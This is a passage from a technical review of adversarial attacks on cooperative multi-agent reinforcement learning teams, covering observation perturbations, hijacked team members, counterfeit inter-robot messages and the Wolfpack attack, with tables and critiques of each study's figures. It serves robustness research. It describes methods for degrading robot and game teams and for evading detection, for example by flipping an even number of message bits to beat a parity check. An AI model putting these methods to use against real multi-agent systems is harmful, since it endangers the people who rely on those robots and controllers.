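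However, their assumptions imply a lower limit that grows only in proportion to $m$. Replace the victims' normal behaviour with their disturbed behaviour one agent at a time. Each replacement shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total variation, and that agent can change the critic's value by at most $B$. Each replacement therefore adds at most $L \epsilon B$ to the expected cost, and all $m$ together add at most

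$$m \epsilon L B .$$

The square comes from a loose step in the proof and is no evidence that several victims multiply each other's effect.

The measurements are consistent with the slower growth. In one task, six agents control two robotic hands that turn objects around each other, and the team incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which one finger moves beyond its permitted range. The attacker disturbed randomly chosen agents with an L-infinity budget of 0.06. The table gives the average cost per episode for four training methods.

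| Training method | No attack | One victim | Two victims | Three victims | Increase with three victims ÷ increase with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 1.6 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 2.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 2.4 |

The ratio would be 9 if growth were proportional to $m^2$ and 3 if it were proportional to $m$. In all 12 attacked settings, the team's reward stayed at or above its normal level, so the team would have seemed to be doing well to someone watching only the reward.

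A second version of the attack uses the reward critic to push the victims towards actions with a higher predicted reward. It also raised the safety cost, and against HASAC-Lag with three victims the cost reached 50.1, higher than with the main version. The likely reason is that a safety limit makes agents avoid rewarding but risky actions, and the attack pushes them back towards those actions through their observations.

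The same tests included a simpler attack that helps show how much resistance matters. It follows the gradient of the cost critic directly to the victims' observations, which accounts for coupling but ignores the other agents' corrections. With three victims, it still achieved 71% to 89% of the cost increase in the table, depending on the training method. If teammates could undo most of the damage, ignoring their corrections should have weakened the attack much more.

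### How far the results carry

A successful white-box attack puts an upper bound on a team's robustness within the stated budget. None of these experiments establishes the worst case, and some show signs that a stronger attack was possible within the same budget.

In the task with the robotic hands, MinMax Attack often did the most damage at a perturbation budget of about 0.06 and less at larger budgets. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack cannot become weaker as the budget grows. Athalye and colleagues list such a drop among five warning signs that an attack has poor gradients. Zhu and colleagues also report that more iterations did not consistently help, so the problem may lie in the critic that guides the attack.

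The perturbation budgets are also hard to compare between studies because the inputs differ in meaning and scale, and the sparse attack has no such budget.

White-box experiments leave open what an outsider could do, and the victims' weights are only part of what these attackers had.

| Attack | Preparation | Needed while the team is running |
|---|---|---|
| c-MBA | Recordings of the trained team and of random behaviour | All agents' observations and policies |
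| RTCA | Many runs of the team, with the shared reward and full state | The full state, all agents' normal actions and the victims' weights |
| Sparse attack | Practice games with the full state and shared reward | The victims' observations and control over their actions |
| MinMax Attack | A critic left over from the team's training | The full state, all agents' policies and the critic |

An attacker who steals one deployed StarCraft agent may well obtain the whole team's weights, but would not see the full state or the other agents' observations during a battle. All of these attacks except the sparse one need such information at every step. MinMax Attack also took about 0.6 seconds per step, far too slow to interfere with a moving robot hand in real time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that needing access to the policies and critics is a limitation. They suggest that an attacker could instead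 train surrogates or estimate gradients from queries, though this would add errors or require many more queries.

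## Experiments in which the attacker cannot read the victims' networks

Some attackers who cannot read the victims' weights can practise against the team in a simulator and see its reward. Others have only recordings of the team's behaviour, and a few have no information about the team. The less an attacker knows, the harder it should be to tell which of the victims' mistakes lower the team return.

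### One agent against its own team

An attacker who controls a team member doesn't have to tamper with any observations, because that agent's actions change what its teammates see. The attacker therefore doesn't need gradients from the teammates' networks or a perturbation that fits a budget. The first obstacle remains, which is finding the behaviour that reduces the team's reward most.

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues train the compromised agent by reinforcement learning. During training, the attacker sees the full state and receives a reward for harming the team. Afterwards, the agent acts only on its own observations. The attacker can't choose which agent to control.

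An adversarial policy could learn from this reward alone. Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) adds a bonus for influencing the teammates. A common measure of influence between agents is mutual information, which shows how much one agent's action reveals about another's next action. For the compromised agent's action $u^c_t$ and the next action $u^i_{t+1}$ of teammate $i$, it is

$$I = H\big(u^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{u}_t^{-c}\big) - H\big(u^i_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{u}_t^{-c}, u^c_t\big) .$$

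$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\mathbf{u}_t^{-c}$ contains the teammates' current actions. The second term is small when the compromised agent's action makes the teammate's next move easy to predict. Li and colleagues keep only the first term, arguing that an attacker can make the second term small by adapting to the teammates without changing what they do.

The first term alone does not measure influence, though. Suppose the compromised agent moves left or right with equal probability. If a teammate attacks one enemy after a move to the left and another after a move to the right, both the first term and the mutual information are 1 bit. If the teammate ignores the compromised agent and picks between the same two enemies with equal probability, the mutual information is 0, but the first term is still 1 bit.

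The full method replaces general uncertainty with specific goals. A second learner, which sees the full state, proposes a target action $t_i$ for each teammate at every step. It earns the same reward for harming the team, so it learns combinations of actions that are bad for the team as a whole. A separate network, trained on observed behaviour, predicts the probability $p_i(t_i)$ that the teammate will take its target action next. For discrete actions, the compromised agent's total reward then works out as

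$$r_t - 2\lambda \sum_i \big(1 - p_i(t_i)\big) ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for harming the team. Raising the probability of one teammate's target action from 0.1 to 0.4 is worth $0.6\lambda$. The second learner is no longer needed once training ends.

Li and colleagues tested AMI on MAPPO teams in six StarCraft battles and six robot-control tasks, and compared it with four other attacks that could also control an agent's actions. AMI did the most damage in 10 of the 12 tasks. In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the compromised agent drew some teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups. The teammates also spread their fire over several enemies instead of killing them one at a time.

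In tests on one battle and one robot, both the one-way measure and the targets increased the damage. Using the full mutual information as the bonus often made the attack weaker than learning from the reward alone, and increasing its weight made the attack weaker still. The best $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the battle and 1 on the robot, and larger values reduced the damage. Measuring influence therefore helps an attacker who already sees a reward, but these tests don't show that it could replace the reward.

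### The test with ten robots

The researchers also tried AMI on ten small wheeled robots, which start at random places in an arena and have to gather. The compromised robot learned its policy in simulation and then used it in the arena without further training. Over ten runs per attack, AMI's average score was 5.43 higher than the next best attack's, and its lead over every other attack was statistically significant.

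The score measures the distances between all the robots, so the compromised robot can raise it just by driving away. In the photographed runs, it did this under the other attacks, while the remaining robots gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the remaining robots left the group and joined the compromised robot. The test shows that a policy learned in simulation can mislead a real teammate, but most of the team still gathered.

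### The same attacks with and without the networks

To isolate the effect of access, the same attack has to run both with and without the networks. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), did this for four ways of controlling a compromised agent:

- **Random:** the agent takes random actions at randomly chosen steps.
- **Timed:** the attacker intervenes when the agent strongly prefers one action, as in the timed attack on Atari players.
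- **Counterfactual:** the agent learns actions that change its teammates' behaviour as much as possible.
- **Zero-sum:** the agent learns actions that minimise the team reward.

The white-box attacker knows the policies, the reward function and the transition probabilities, whereas the black-box attacker has only recordings of the team. It uses these recordings to train copies of the agents' policies and a model of the environment, and to infer a reward function that would explain the team's behaviour.

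The experiments used a QMIX team of three Marines, and MADDPG teams in two tasks with simple moving agents. The table gives the percentage of battles the Marines won, which was 95.5% without an attack.

| Share of steps with a replaced action | Access | Random | Timed | Counterfactual | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | White-box | 32.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| 25% | Black-box | 47.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 52.8 |
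| 50% | White-box | 6.5 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | Black-box | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 14.4 |
| 100% | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Losing access to the victims' networks made no consistent difference. The timed and counterfactual attacks did slightly better without access when they replaced 25% of the actions. Random actions require no knowledge of the networks, so their win rates with and without access should be equal, but at 25% they differ by 15.5 percentage points. Something other than access evidently affects the win rates, and only the zero-sum attack shows a gap clearly larger than 15.5 points.

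Only the zero-sum attack relies on the team reward. It needs the inferred reward, the copied policies and the learned environment model all to be reasonably accurate over many steps. The counterfactual attack does not use the reward and is designed only to change what the teammates do. At the lowest attack rate and without access to the networks, the Marines won 13.5% of battles under the counterfactual attack and 52.8% under the zero-sum attack. In a task where three agents must each occupy a landmark, the two black-box attacks were about equally effective, leaving an average of 1.15 and 1.09 landmarks occupied instead of 1.61. Targeting an inferred team reward therefore gave the attacker no reliable advantage.

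The study reports that the attacks cut the team reward by between 33% and 89.6%. Both figures come from the timed attack when it replaced every action, with the 33% drop in the landmark task and the 89.6% drop in StarCraft. In that case the random attack intervenes at the same steps, so the timed attack must be stronger because it imposes worse actions. Liu and colleagues instead attribute its strength to its choice of moments.

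The 100% row also shows that an attacker needs little skill in this battle. When one Marine acts at random throughout, its two teammates have to face three enemies, and they always lose. Only results at the lower attack rates can show whether an attack is clever or crude.

### Perturbing observations through an imitation of the team

An attacker who can't control an agent has to influence it by perturbing its observations, but lacks the victims' gradients for computing the perturbation. AdapAM, an attack by Chen and colleagues, instead uses a model that imitates the team. The attack first learns which agent to disturb at each step and which harmful action to steer it toward. It then computes the perturbation on the imitation model and applies it to the real agent's observations.

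For each agent, a generator learns to choose actions from observations, while a discriminator learns to tell the generator's behaviour from the recorded behaviour. The two improve together until the generator acts much like the real agent. To make the agent take the target action $t$, the attacker then minimises

$$\|\tilde{o} - o\|_2 + \max\Big( \max_{a \neq t} Z_a(\tilde{o}) - Z_t(\tilde{o}), \; 0 \Big) ,$$

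where $Z_a$ is the imitation's score for action $a$ before the softmax. If the imitation gives the Stalker scores of 6.1 for attacking, 5.9 for stepping back and 3.0 for walking north, the second term starts at 3.1 for walking north and reaches zero when that action draws level with the best alternative.

Once the target action is ahead, increasing its lead does not improve the formula's value. This keeps the perturbation small, but a slight difference between the imitation and the real agent could make the attack fail. Requiring a clear lead would make the attack more reliable but the perturbation larger. Chen and colleagues cite a 100% success rate for this kind of perturbation, but that rate applies to the network on which the attacker computes it, and the real agent is a different network.

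AdapAM also uses more information than the label "black-box" suggests. The part that selects victims and actions takes in the full state and learns from the negative of the team's reward, and the attacker can override the agents' actions during training. Andam and colleagues therefore list it as an attack that requires observations, actions, rewards and the environment. It doesn't need the victims' weights, but it deals with the first obstacle as the 2020 attack does, by training against the team.

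The table gives the percentage of games QMIX teams won in four StarCraft battles when the attacker intervened at every step. The two-step attack is the white-box attack from 2020. Both it and AMI use one fixed agent.

| Map | No attack | AdapAM, one agent at a time | AMI, controlling one agent | Two-step attack, one agent | Random noise, all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100 | 0 | 17 | 25 | 0 |
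| 8m | 100 | 0 | 25 | 32 | 6 |
| bane_vs_bane | 100 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 16 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 28 | 39 | 47 | 23 |

AdapAM outperformed an attack that could read the real weights and even one that completely controlled an agent's actions. No perturbation can do more than perfect control of the same agent, so AdapAM probably did better because it could change victims. On these maps, being able to change victims apparently helped more than being able to read the weights.

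In the two largest teams, random noise on every agent did more damage than AdapAM's single, well-chosen perturbation. But the noise was also larger. Its biggest change to any one input averaged 0.35 on 1c3s5z and 0.39 on 27m_vs_30m, compared with 0.14 and 0.19 for AdapAM. It was also easier to detect in the largest team, where a detector of abnormal actions had an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.91 for the noise and 0.36 for AdapAM.

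The pattern was the same for teams that had trained against a variety of attackers. AdapAM reduced the win rate to 0% on 1c3s5z, and noise on all agents was again the stronger attack against the two largest teams.

### Counterfeit messages

When agents exchange messages, an attacker who intercepts them can change part of an agent's input without touching its sensors. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who has recordings of the agents' observations, messages and actions but never sees the reward or practises against the team.

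The attacker first trains copies of the agents on the recordings. With no reward to learn from, it scores behaviour by how surprising it is:

$$R_{adv} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \hat{\pi}_j(u^j \mid o^j, m^j) .$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_j$ is the copy of agent $j$, and $m^j$ contains the messages that the agent receives. An action scores about 0.1 if the copy gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The reasoning is that trained agents mostly take actions that earn reward, so the actions they rarely take are probably bad for them.

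This shortcut avoids the first obstacle, but a rare action may be harmless. Lin and colleagues similarly warned in 2020 that wrong actions do not necessarily reduce reward. The recordings also contain few rare actions, so the critic trained on these scores has to extrapolate to the behaviour the attacker wants to cause. However, the critic estimates future scores as well as immediate ones, so it can favour actions that lead the team into unfamiliar situations later.

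Each message consists of 16 bits, and a bit is either 0 or 1, so an ordinary gradient step is impossible. The attacker's network instead outputs a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for each bit $m$, and the altered bit is

$$\tilde{m} = \delta (1 - m) + (1 - \delta) m .$$

The bit stays the same when $\delta = 0$ and flips when $\delta = 1$. The formula changes smoothly between these values, so the attacker can follow a gradient from the critic through the copied agents to $\delta$. A penalty on the number of flips limits how many bits change.

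Wu and colleagues tested the attack in three tasks. In the first, two blind robots try to catch a prey using messages from three others that can see it. In the second, four robots hunt a prey that each sees only at close range. In the third, one agent tells another which coloured goal to approach. They compared the attack's learned bit flips with random flips of the same number of bits. In simulation, the learned flips did more damage at every number of flips, though the gap narrowed as the number fell. In the second task, random flips had almost no effect at any number, probably because the robots could also rely on their own sensors.

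The researchers then ran the policies on real robots for three episodes per task. The table shows the average reward per robot and the average number of times each robot touched its target, which the team tries to maximise.

| Task | Reward, learned flips | Reward, random flips | Contacts, learned flips | Contacts, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind robots catch a prey | −0.71 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
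| Short-sighted robots hunt a prey | −0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Listener finds a goal | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The averages in the second row are calculated from the values for the four individual robots, because the averages printed for the learned flips repeat those of the first task. Overall, the paper reports that the reward was 465% lower under the learned flips than under random flips in simulation, and 201% lower on real robots. Such percentages mean little when the reward under random flips is close to zero, as it is in the second row. The contacts are easier to interpret and show that the robots hardly ever reached their targets under the learned flips.

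These results show that an attacker can do serious harm with an invented reward, but not how much stronger the attack would be with the true reward or the real networks. The study compares the attack only with random flips and another way of altering the bits. The tasks also make the attack easier, because a blind robot that receives false directions has no other way to find its prey. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is even or odd. This would expose an odd number of flips, but an attacker could avoid detection by always flipping an even number.

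### Making observations disagree

Andam and colleagues also withhold actions from the attacker. Their first attack, Misalign, uses only the team's observations. It relies on the fact that cooperating agents often see the same things, so one agent's observation helps to predict another's.

The attacker records observations and trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation from those of all the others, $o^{-i}$. The average error over $n$ agents is

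$$J(\mathbf{o}; \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| f_\theta(o^{-i}) - o^i \big\|_2^2 .$$

During the attack, the attacker looks for perturbations that make this error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\eta^1, \dots, \eta^n} J(\mathbf{o} + \boldsymbol{\eta}; \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\eta^i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every agent } i .$$

The attacker can solve this with PGD because $f_\theta$ is its own network. No gradient has to pass through the victims' networks, their choice of action or the game.

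Suppose two agents always shoot the weakest enemy they see, and enemies A and B have health values of 0.50 and 0.55. An attacker who can change each observed value by up to 0.1 can show the first agent 0.40 and 0.65, and the second agent 0.60 and 0.45. The first agent now shoots A and the second shoots B, so neither enemy dies quickly. The attacker doesn't need to know the agents' rule, only that their observations usually agree.

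But a large prediction error does not necessarily harm the team. The attacker may use up its budget on entries that no agent relies on, because $J$ does not distinguish these from the entries that decide a battle. The attack works to the extent that the features the agents share are also the ones they use to coordinate.

The attack needs little data. The main tests used observations from 5,000 steps, and 1,000 were enough for a damaging attack. Pham and colleagues, by comparison, collected a million transitions for their main comparison. A single gradient step also worked satisfactorily, which would help an attacker who has to act in real time. However, the attacker must see every agent's observation at each step, which few outsiders could do.

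### Attacking without any information

The second attack, Hadamard, uses no observations at all. Each agent receives a fixed kind of pattern in which every affected entry goes up or down by the full budget. The patterns form the rows of

$$\boldsymbol{\eta} = \epsilon \tilde{H}, \qquad \tilde{H} \tilde{H}^{\top} = \tilde{d} \, \mathbf{1}, \qquad \tilde{d} = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 d \rfloor} .$$

$\tilde{H}$ contains one row per agent, taken from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the identity matrix, and $\tilde{d}$ is the largest power of two that does not exceed the number of inputs $d$. With four entries, the rows are

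$$(+,+,+,+), \quad (+,-,+,-), \quad (+,+,-,-), \quad (+,-,-,+) .$$

Any two of them agree in exactly two places and differ in the other two. For the Stalker's 96 inputs, $\tilde{d}$ is 64, and the remaining 32 inputs stay unchanged.

The attack again tries to push the agents' views apart. With more than two agents, the patterns cannot all point in opposite directions from one another, so the researchers chose perpendicular ones. Exact orthogonality may not matter, because two lists of 64 random signs agree in 32 places on average, usually give or take about four, which makes them nearly orthogonal. The study compares the attack with uniform, normal, exponential and time-correlated noise, but not with random signs at full strength, so part of the advantage over uniform noise could come simply from moving every affected entry as far as the budget allows.

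### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on three groups of tasks, mainly against teams trained with MAPPO. They compared the attacks with whichever of the four kinds of noise did the most damage, and with a white-box attack that lowers the probability of each agent's preferred action.

| Group | Tasks | Agents | Inputs per agent | Misalign | Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
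| Collecting food on a grid | 10 | 3–4 | 15–18 | Strongest when all agents see the whole grid and must act together | As good or better when agents see little |
| Robots in a warehouse | 6 | 4 | 71–351 | Effective, and more useful as the robots see more | Slightly better when robots see only a 3 × 3 area |
| StarCraft battles | 6 | 5–27 | 82–285 | Consistently effective | Little or no better than noise in three battles |

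Misalign is weaker when agents see mostly different things, because the attacker's network then has little to predict and so little to disrupt. Hadamard does not have this weakness, but it did not clearly beat noise in 10m_vs_11m, 27m_vs_30m and protoss_5_vs_5. These battles range from 5 to 27 agents and from 92 to 285 inputs, so neither team size nor observation length explains the failures.

The warehouse tasks provide a rough test of the third obstacle, low-dimensional observations, because widening each robot's view lengthens its observation from 71 to 351 numbers. By the linear argument, the required change per input should then fall by a factor of about 2.2. Misalign became more useful with the wider view, but that view also gives the robots more in common, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Both attacks also lowered the return in food-collecting tasks with only 15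 to 18 inputs, although these tests used budgets of up to 0.75, compared with at most 0.2 elsewhere.

A limited attacker may also settle for slowing the team down. With the largest budget, Misalign made episodes in one food-collecting task last 286% longer than normal.

Both attacks normally disturb every agent. Misalign generally still worked when it disturbed only half of them or more, choosing the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from the others'. Hadamard lost more of its effect because it picked its victims at random. When Hadamard used Misalign's network to choose them, the return fell further, by an average of 11.5% of its normal level in the food tasks and about 6% in the other two groups. In a few settings, this selection made the attack slightly weaker.

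### Can an attacker do without the team return?

Not every attacker has to overcome the first obstacle, estimating the team return. Misalign and Hadamard lower the return without estimating it. Lee and colleagues also move away from such estimates, using a criterion from information theory instead of Q-values. Their attack targets the interaction between groups of agents by hiding parts of the agents' observations or changing an action.

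How much an attacker loses without access to the victims' weights is harder to determine. According to Andam and colleagues, Misalign came close to the white-box attack in two StarCraft battles, but the white-box attack was generally stronger elsewhere. Their white-box attack only pushes agents away from their preferred actions and, like Misalign, doesn't estimate the team return. The gap between the two therefore measures the loss from not having the weights, but not how much a good estimate of the return would add. A white-box attacker with such an estimate might be further ahead.

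Earlier results suggest that such an estimate is more useful when the attacker can change only a few actions. On 2s3z, random actions were enough when they continued for the whole battle, but an attacker limited to about a tenth of an agent's actions had to learn which ones to change. Misalign and Hadamard disturb many agents at every step, so an attacker using them has less need to know which mistakes are worst.

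The choice of victims raises the same issue. Misalign picks the agents whose observations overlap most. Overlap may indicate close cooperation, but it doesn't measure how much an agent's failure would hurt the team. In 1c3s5z, the team can hardly win without its Colossus but often wins with a misbehaving Zealot. The five Zealots fight side by side and may well have the most similar observations, so an attacker who could disturb only one agent might choose a Zealot instead of the Colossus.

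Misalign has no direct single-agent counterpart because it needs teammates whose observations should agree. An attacker who can see and disturb all of those observations can target this agreement without knowing the victims' weights or the team reward.

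## Comparative studies: do attacks designed for teams do more damage than simple ones?

An attack designed for teams is only worth the extra effort if it does more damage than a simpler one. The cleanest check is to run both on the same trained team with the same budget. Suppose random noise lowers the team's reward by 2 points, a gradient attack that only pushes agents off their preferred actions lowers it by 6, and an attack that also estimates the team return lowers it by 7. The gradient then adds 4 points of damage over random noise, and estimating the team return adds only 1 more.

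MARLSafe, a 2022 test suite from Guo and colleagues, was an early step towards comparing simple attacks with those designed for teams. It tests states, rewards and actions separately. On 2s3z, the QMIX team lost over 90% of its games under FGSM, which left little room for a Stalker trained to work against the team to do more damage. The Stalker also chose its actions freely, while FGSM could only alter observations, so the gap between the two results doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating the team return.

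### Thirteen disturbances on the same teams

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is a much larger comparison. The researchers trained teams with three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO but made for agents with different roles. The 18 tasks come from four simulated environments: robot hands that handle objects together, groups of quadrotor drones, road traffic, and voltage control in power grids with up to 38 agents. The researchers also varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 versions of each set-up, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

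That makes $5 \times 18 \times 34 = 3{,}060$ combinations. The researchers tested each one under 27 conditions, or 82,620 experiments in total. One condition has no disturbance, 13 apply a disturbance while the team plays, and 13 start from the state a disturbance left behind and continue without further disturbance.

Six kinds of disturbance affect agents directly:

| | Random | Greedy | Learned |
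|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | A gradient attack moves the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from normal | An adversary learns by reinforcement learning how to perturb observations |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest Q-value, or the least likely action if there are no Q-values | An adversary learns by reinforcement learning which actions lower the team reward |

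Each kind comes in two versions, one that affects all agents with a strength of 0.1 and one that affects a single agent with a strength of 0.2. The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment itself, for instance the size of obstacles. For observations, the strength is the perturbation budget. For actions, it is the weight $\epsilon$ of the harmful policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the mixture

$$\epsilon \hat{\pi} + (1 - \epsilon) \pi ,$$

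so an agent with $\epsilon = 0.2$ follows the harmful policy in one step out of five on average. The appendix, however, describes the learned policy for a single agent as acting all the time, which would make it a far stronger disturbance than the other two in its row.

This design comes close to separating the obstacles. The greedy observation attack needs a gradient but no estimate of the team return, while the learned attack also takes the long-term reward into account. Comparing the two would show how much damage considering long-term reward adds. However, the study's conclusions don't rank random, greedy and learned attacks by damage. They address whether a team that does well under one condition also does well under another.

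Under mild disturbances, the teams that earned the most reward in normal conditions also tended to hold up best. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage, whether the attacks were random, greedy or learned. The link therefore seems to depend more on how much damage an attack does than on how the attacker found it. A high score in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how a team will perform under a severe attack.

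A team that withstands one kind of disturbance may still fail under another. Disturbances were grouped by whether they affected observations, actions or the environment, and robustness correlated less between groups than within them. The researchers report a similar pattern when disturbances are grouped by whether they affect one agent or all agents.

The statistics support the first of these differences better than the second. The test for the three groups uses 156 correlations, but 13 disturbances have only 78 distinct pairs, so it probably includes every pair twice. The test's F statistic compares the differences between groups with the spread within them. Counting each pair once would lower it from 9.53 to about 4.7, which is still significant at the 5% level. The same correction would lower the F statistic for one agent against all agents from 4.36 to about 2.1, which is not significant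 at that level. Even without the correction, the number of disturbed agents accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the correlations.

The correlations describe teams that had not trained against any attack. For teams that had, the researchers point to two earlier methods. Teams trained with the first withstood disturbed actions but not disturbed observations. Teams trained with the second coped with small disturbances to every agent but failed when a single agent was heavily disturbed.

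Their budgets also make the two scopes hard to compare. If the budget limits the change to each input and all agents have equally long observations, a strength of 0.1 on two agents allows the same total change as 0.2 on one. A strength of 0.1 on all 38 agents of the largest power grid allows 19 times that total.

### The trained team matters as much as the attack

MADDPG teams were more robust to disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams were more robust to disturbed observations. The researchers attribute the first result to the noise that MADDPG adds to the agents' actions throughout training, and the second to the centralised critics of MAPPO and HAPPO. But MADDPG has centralised critics too, so they can't be the whole explanation. An observation attack may look strong against MADDPG robots only because MADDPG teams are more vulnerable to disturbed observations.

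In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected performance more than switching to another training method. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35%, without any training against attacks. Part of this gain arises because the researchers selected settings by the same measures that they then report. Still, differences of this size make it risky to compare attacks from different papers if each paper trained its own teams.

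The tests that begin after a disturbance measure how well a team can recover. In one task, two drones under greedy observation noise flew to roughly the right places but could not hold their positions. When the noise stopped, they reached their goals from wherever the attack had left them. The attack did harm only because it continued, much as in the lever task.

### A single-agent attack on the 2020 test

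AAT, a transformer attack by He and colleagues, was designed for single agents, but they also tested it on a team. They copied the 2020 set-up, with a QMIX team on 2s3z and one Stalker as the victim. Averaged over ten random seeds, AAT lowered both the reward and the win rate more than five other attacks, including PA-AD. It also lowered the reward more than Lin and colleagues' team attack, which the paper labels FGSMLW.

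AAT contains nothing specific to teams. It learns from recordings of earlier attacks, which in the single-agent tests came in equal parts from random noise, FGSM and three other methods. From these recordings it estimates the advantage of each perturbation $\delta$,

$$A = Q(s, a, \delta) - V(s, a), \qquad \tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|} .$$

$Q$ estimates how well the attack goes after this perturbation, and $V$ estimates how well the attacker can expect it to go in that situation. The second formula limits the influence of extreme estimates. With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while 9 becomes 0.9. During the attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available, and the transformer uses the recent history to generate a perturbation intended to achieve that advantage.

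The recordings show what happens when an attack continues, so AAT's estimates don't assume good play from the next step onward. AAT therefore avoids the first obstacle as the 2020 attack does, by learning from the effects of sustained interference, and its designers didn't need to know that the victim had teammates. This counts against the view that a team with one fixed victim needs an attack designed for teams.

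AAT depends on recordings of attacks that already work, so its success does not mean that harmful mistakes are easy to find. In the Atari game Seaquest, a DQN agent normally scored 2,385. AAT cut this to 360 after learning from attacks that had reduced the score by more than 80%, but only to 2,326 after learning from random attacks. On 2s3z, damaging examples are easy to find because the team loses nearly every game when one Stalker acts randomly.

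The comparison with the 2020 attack is also weaker than it sounds, because AAT appears to have beaten the less damaging version of that attack. The baseline's label, FGSMLW, suggests the FGSM version, and d-JSMA is not among the paper's named baselines. In the 2020 experiment, FGSM did much less damage than d-JSMA.

The way of measuring perturbations may also have favoured AAT. He and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the perturbation, whereas FGSM changes every input by the same amount. With an L2 limit of 1, FGSM can change each of the Stalker's 96 inputs by about 0.10, while an attack that changes only the four most useful inputs can change each by 0.5. If FGSM was held to the same limit, much of its perturbation went to inputs that hardly matter.

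### Wolfpack: attacking the agents that help

An attack on a single fixed victim ignores the teammates' reactions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack around them. It first disturbs one agent and then the teammates most likely to come to its aid. Wolfpack replaces actions directly and leaves observations alone, so it has only the first obstacle to deal with. It works in four steps:

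1. A transformer trained on recorded games predicts the next states and observations. The attacker uses the predictions to estimate how far $Q_{tot}$ would fall if an attack began at each of the next 20 steps, and favours the steps with the largest fall.
2. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$.
3. The attacker selects $m$ other agents as likely helpers.
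4. For the next three steps, the attacker replaces the helpers' actions in the same way.

The estimated fall in the first step is a sum over the whole attack,

$$\Delta Q_t^{WP} = \sum_{l=t}^{t+3} \big[ Q_{tot}(s_l, \mathbf{u}_l) - Q_{tot}(s_l, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_l) \big] ,$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_l$ is the joint action after the attacker's changes. Each term assumes good play from the next step on, but the next term then deducts the loss from the next mistake. With accurate values, the sum gives the correct damage for a four-step attack. It would still miss the best attack in the lever task, which has to continue for ten steps.

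The argument for the third step is less direct. The attacker calculates how one step of training on the fall in $Q_{tot}$ would change each agent's Q-values, and picks the agents whose values would change most. This measures the effect of training, but a team with fixed networks doesn't learn during a battle. In a VDN team, $Q_{tot}$ is a sum, so the terms of the undisturbed agents cancel and the rule as written finds no helpers, although the researchers report similar results for VDN. In two battles with QMIX teams, picking the agents closest to the first victim instead of using this rule made the attack weaker, as did choosing the time at random.

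The table compares Wolfpack with random changes to actions and with EGA, an attack that combines several adversaries and imposes the lowest-rated action on one agent at a time. It gives the percentage of games won by ordinary QMIX teams, averaged over five random seeds.

| Map | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 98.0 | 80.4 | 54.0 | 39.8 |
| 3m | 99.2 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
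| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2 | 91.4 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
| 8m | 97.6 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 11.4 |
| MMM | 99.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 10.4 |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 59.2 |
| Average | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |

On average, EGA did only slightly more damage than random changes, and it did slightly less on 8m and MMM. Targeting low Q-values one agent at a time evidently helps an attacker little. Wolfpack did far more damage than EGA on every map except 3s_vs_3z, where EGA was stronger.

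Part of this lead may come from a larger budget, because the limit counts the steps at which the attacker intervenes, not the actions it replaces. On 8m, Wolfpack attacks one agent for one step and then three helpers for three steps, replacing ten actions in four steps. On MMM, it does this twice with four helpers, replacing 26 actions in eight steps. A single-agent attack with the same number of steps could replace only four actions on 8m and eight on MMM.

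The result on 3m is more informative because Wolfpack can disturb at most one agent at a time in a team of three, so it has no such advantage. It still cut the win rate to 31.0%, compared with 66.5% for EGA. Most of that difference must come from the choice of when to attack and which agent to target.

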